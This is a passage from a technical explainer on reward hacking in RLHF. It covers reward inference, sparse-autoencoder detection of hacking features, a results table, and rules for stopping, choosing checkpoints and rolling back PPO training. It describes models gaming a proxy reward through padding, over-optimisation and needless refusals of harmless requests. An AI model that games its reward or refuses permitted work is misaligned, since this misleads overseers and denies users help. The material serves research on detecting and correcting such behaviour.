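If $R$ gives the later answer 2 and each earlier answer 0, it assigns the correct choice a probability of 65%, and the loss is 0.43. With only one earlier answer, this would be the Bradley-Terry loss. As in DPO, the reasoning is that if RLHF produced the best policy under a KL penalty, we can infer an answer's reward from the change in its probability.

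A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a small number of active features. It then breaks each score into contributions from those features. Beigi and colleagues take examples of known reward hacking and flag the features that contribute unusually much to their scores. Suppose a feature for repeated points adds 0.9 on average to the scores of hacked answers, compared with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across all answers. They would flag this feature because 0.9 is three standard deviations above the overall average, and their threshold is two. The detection score for a new answer is the total contribution of the flagged features.

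The table reports tests on three known kinds of reward hacking. It gives the chance that a hacked answer gets a higher detection score than an ordinary one; random guessing would give 0.5.

| Kind of reward hacking | Proxy reward alone | Simple rule for that kind | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

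The team then trained models further, penalising the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the behaviour, so it is better at finding more instances of a known exploit than at discovering a new one. Some claims are also stronger than the reported results support. The introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 between the inferred and true rewards, but the rank correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89. The detection results don't establish the claimed precision of over 90%, because precision depends on a threshold and on how common hacking is.

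IR3 can also misdiagnose a habit, because it attributes every difference between the two models to a reward. A habit that came from a faulty critic or a coding error during PPO would look like one the reward model had scored highly. If the team still has the original reward model, rescoring the answers with it can show whether it did score the habit highly.

### Stopping, choosing a checkpoint and rolling back

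Developers can use held-out data to choose a checkpoint. In their mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues used 16 attempts at each of 500 held-out problems to pick each run's best checkpoint, then reported its accuracy on separate benchmarks. Lambert recommends tracking held-out evaluations and reading sample outputs throughout training. Developers can also withdraw a model after release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but that doesn't repair the training run.

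A team should write down its stopping rule before training, because a rising reward curve can make people reluctant to stop. One reasonable rule is to pause when the second reward model's score has fallen at two consecutive evaluations while the proxy reward rose, and to stop if a blind human comparison confirms the decline. A single bad evaluation is weak grounds for stopping because quality changes slowly near its peak.

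Wei and colleagues used a separate test, which matters because choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours lucky scores. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3.7 points better than average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes that advantage. When two checkpoints are too close to tell apart, the one nearer the reference model is the safer choice, which in the invented run is step 200.

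Rolling back only the policy can create a new fault, because a critic from step 600 has learned to forecast returns for the policy at step 600, not for an earlier one. A complete checkpoint includes the policy, the critic, their optimiser states, the current KL weight and any running averages used to normalise rewards. For two 7-billion-parameter networks, the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages take about 168 GB, while a 16-bit copy of the policy takes 14 GB. A team can therefore save complete checkpoints occasionally and 16-bit policy copies for evaluation much more often.

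Training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the signals diverged, even if nobody noticed the divergence until much later. Something must also change before training resumes, or PPO will probably find the same exploit again. In the invented run, the team could collect new comparisons between short and padded answers and retrain the reward model. The old critic would then predict the wrong scores, so the team would need to train it on fresh responses from the frozen policy before the first new policy update.
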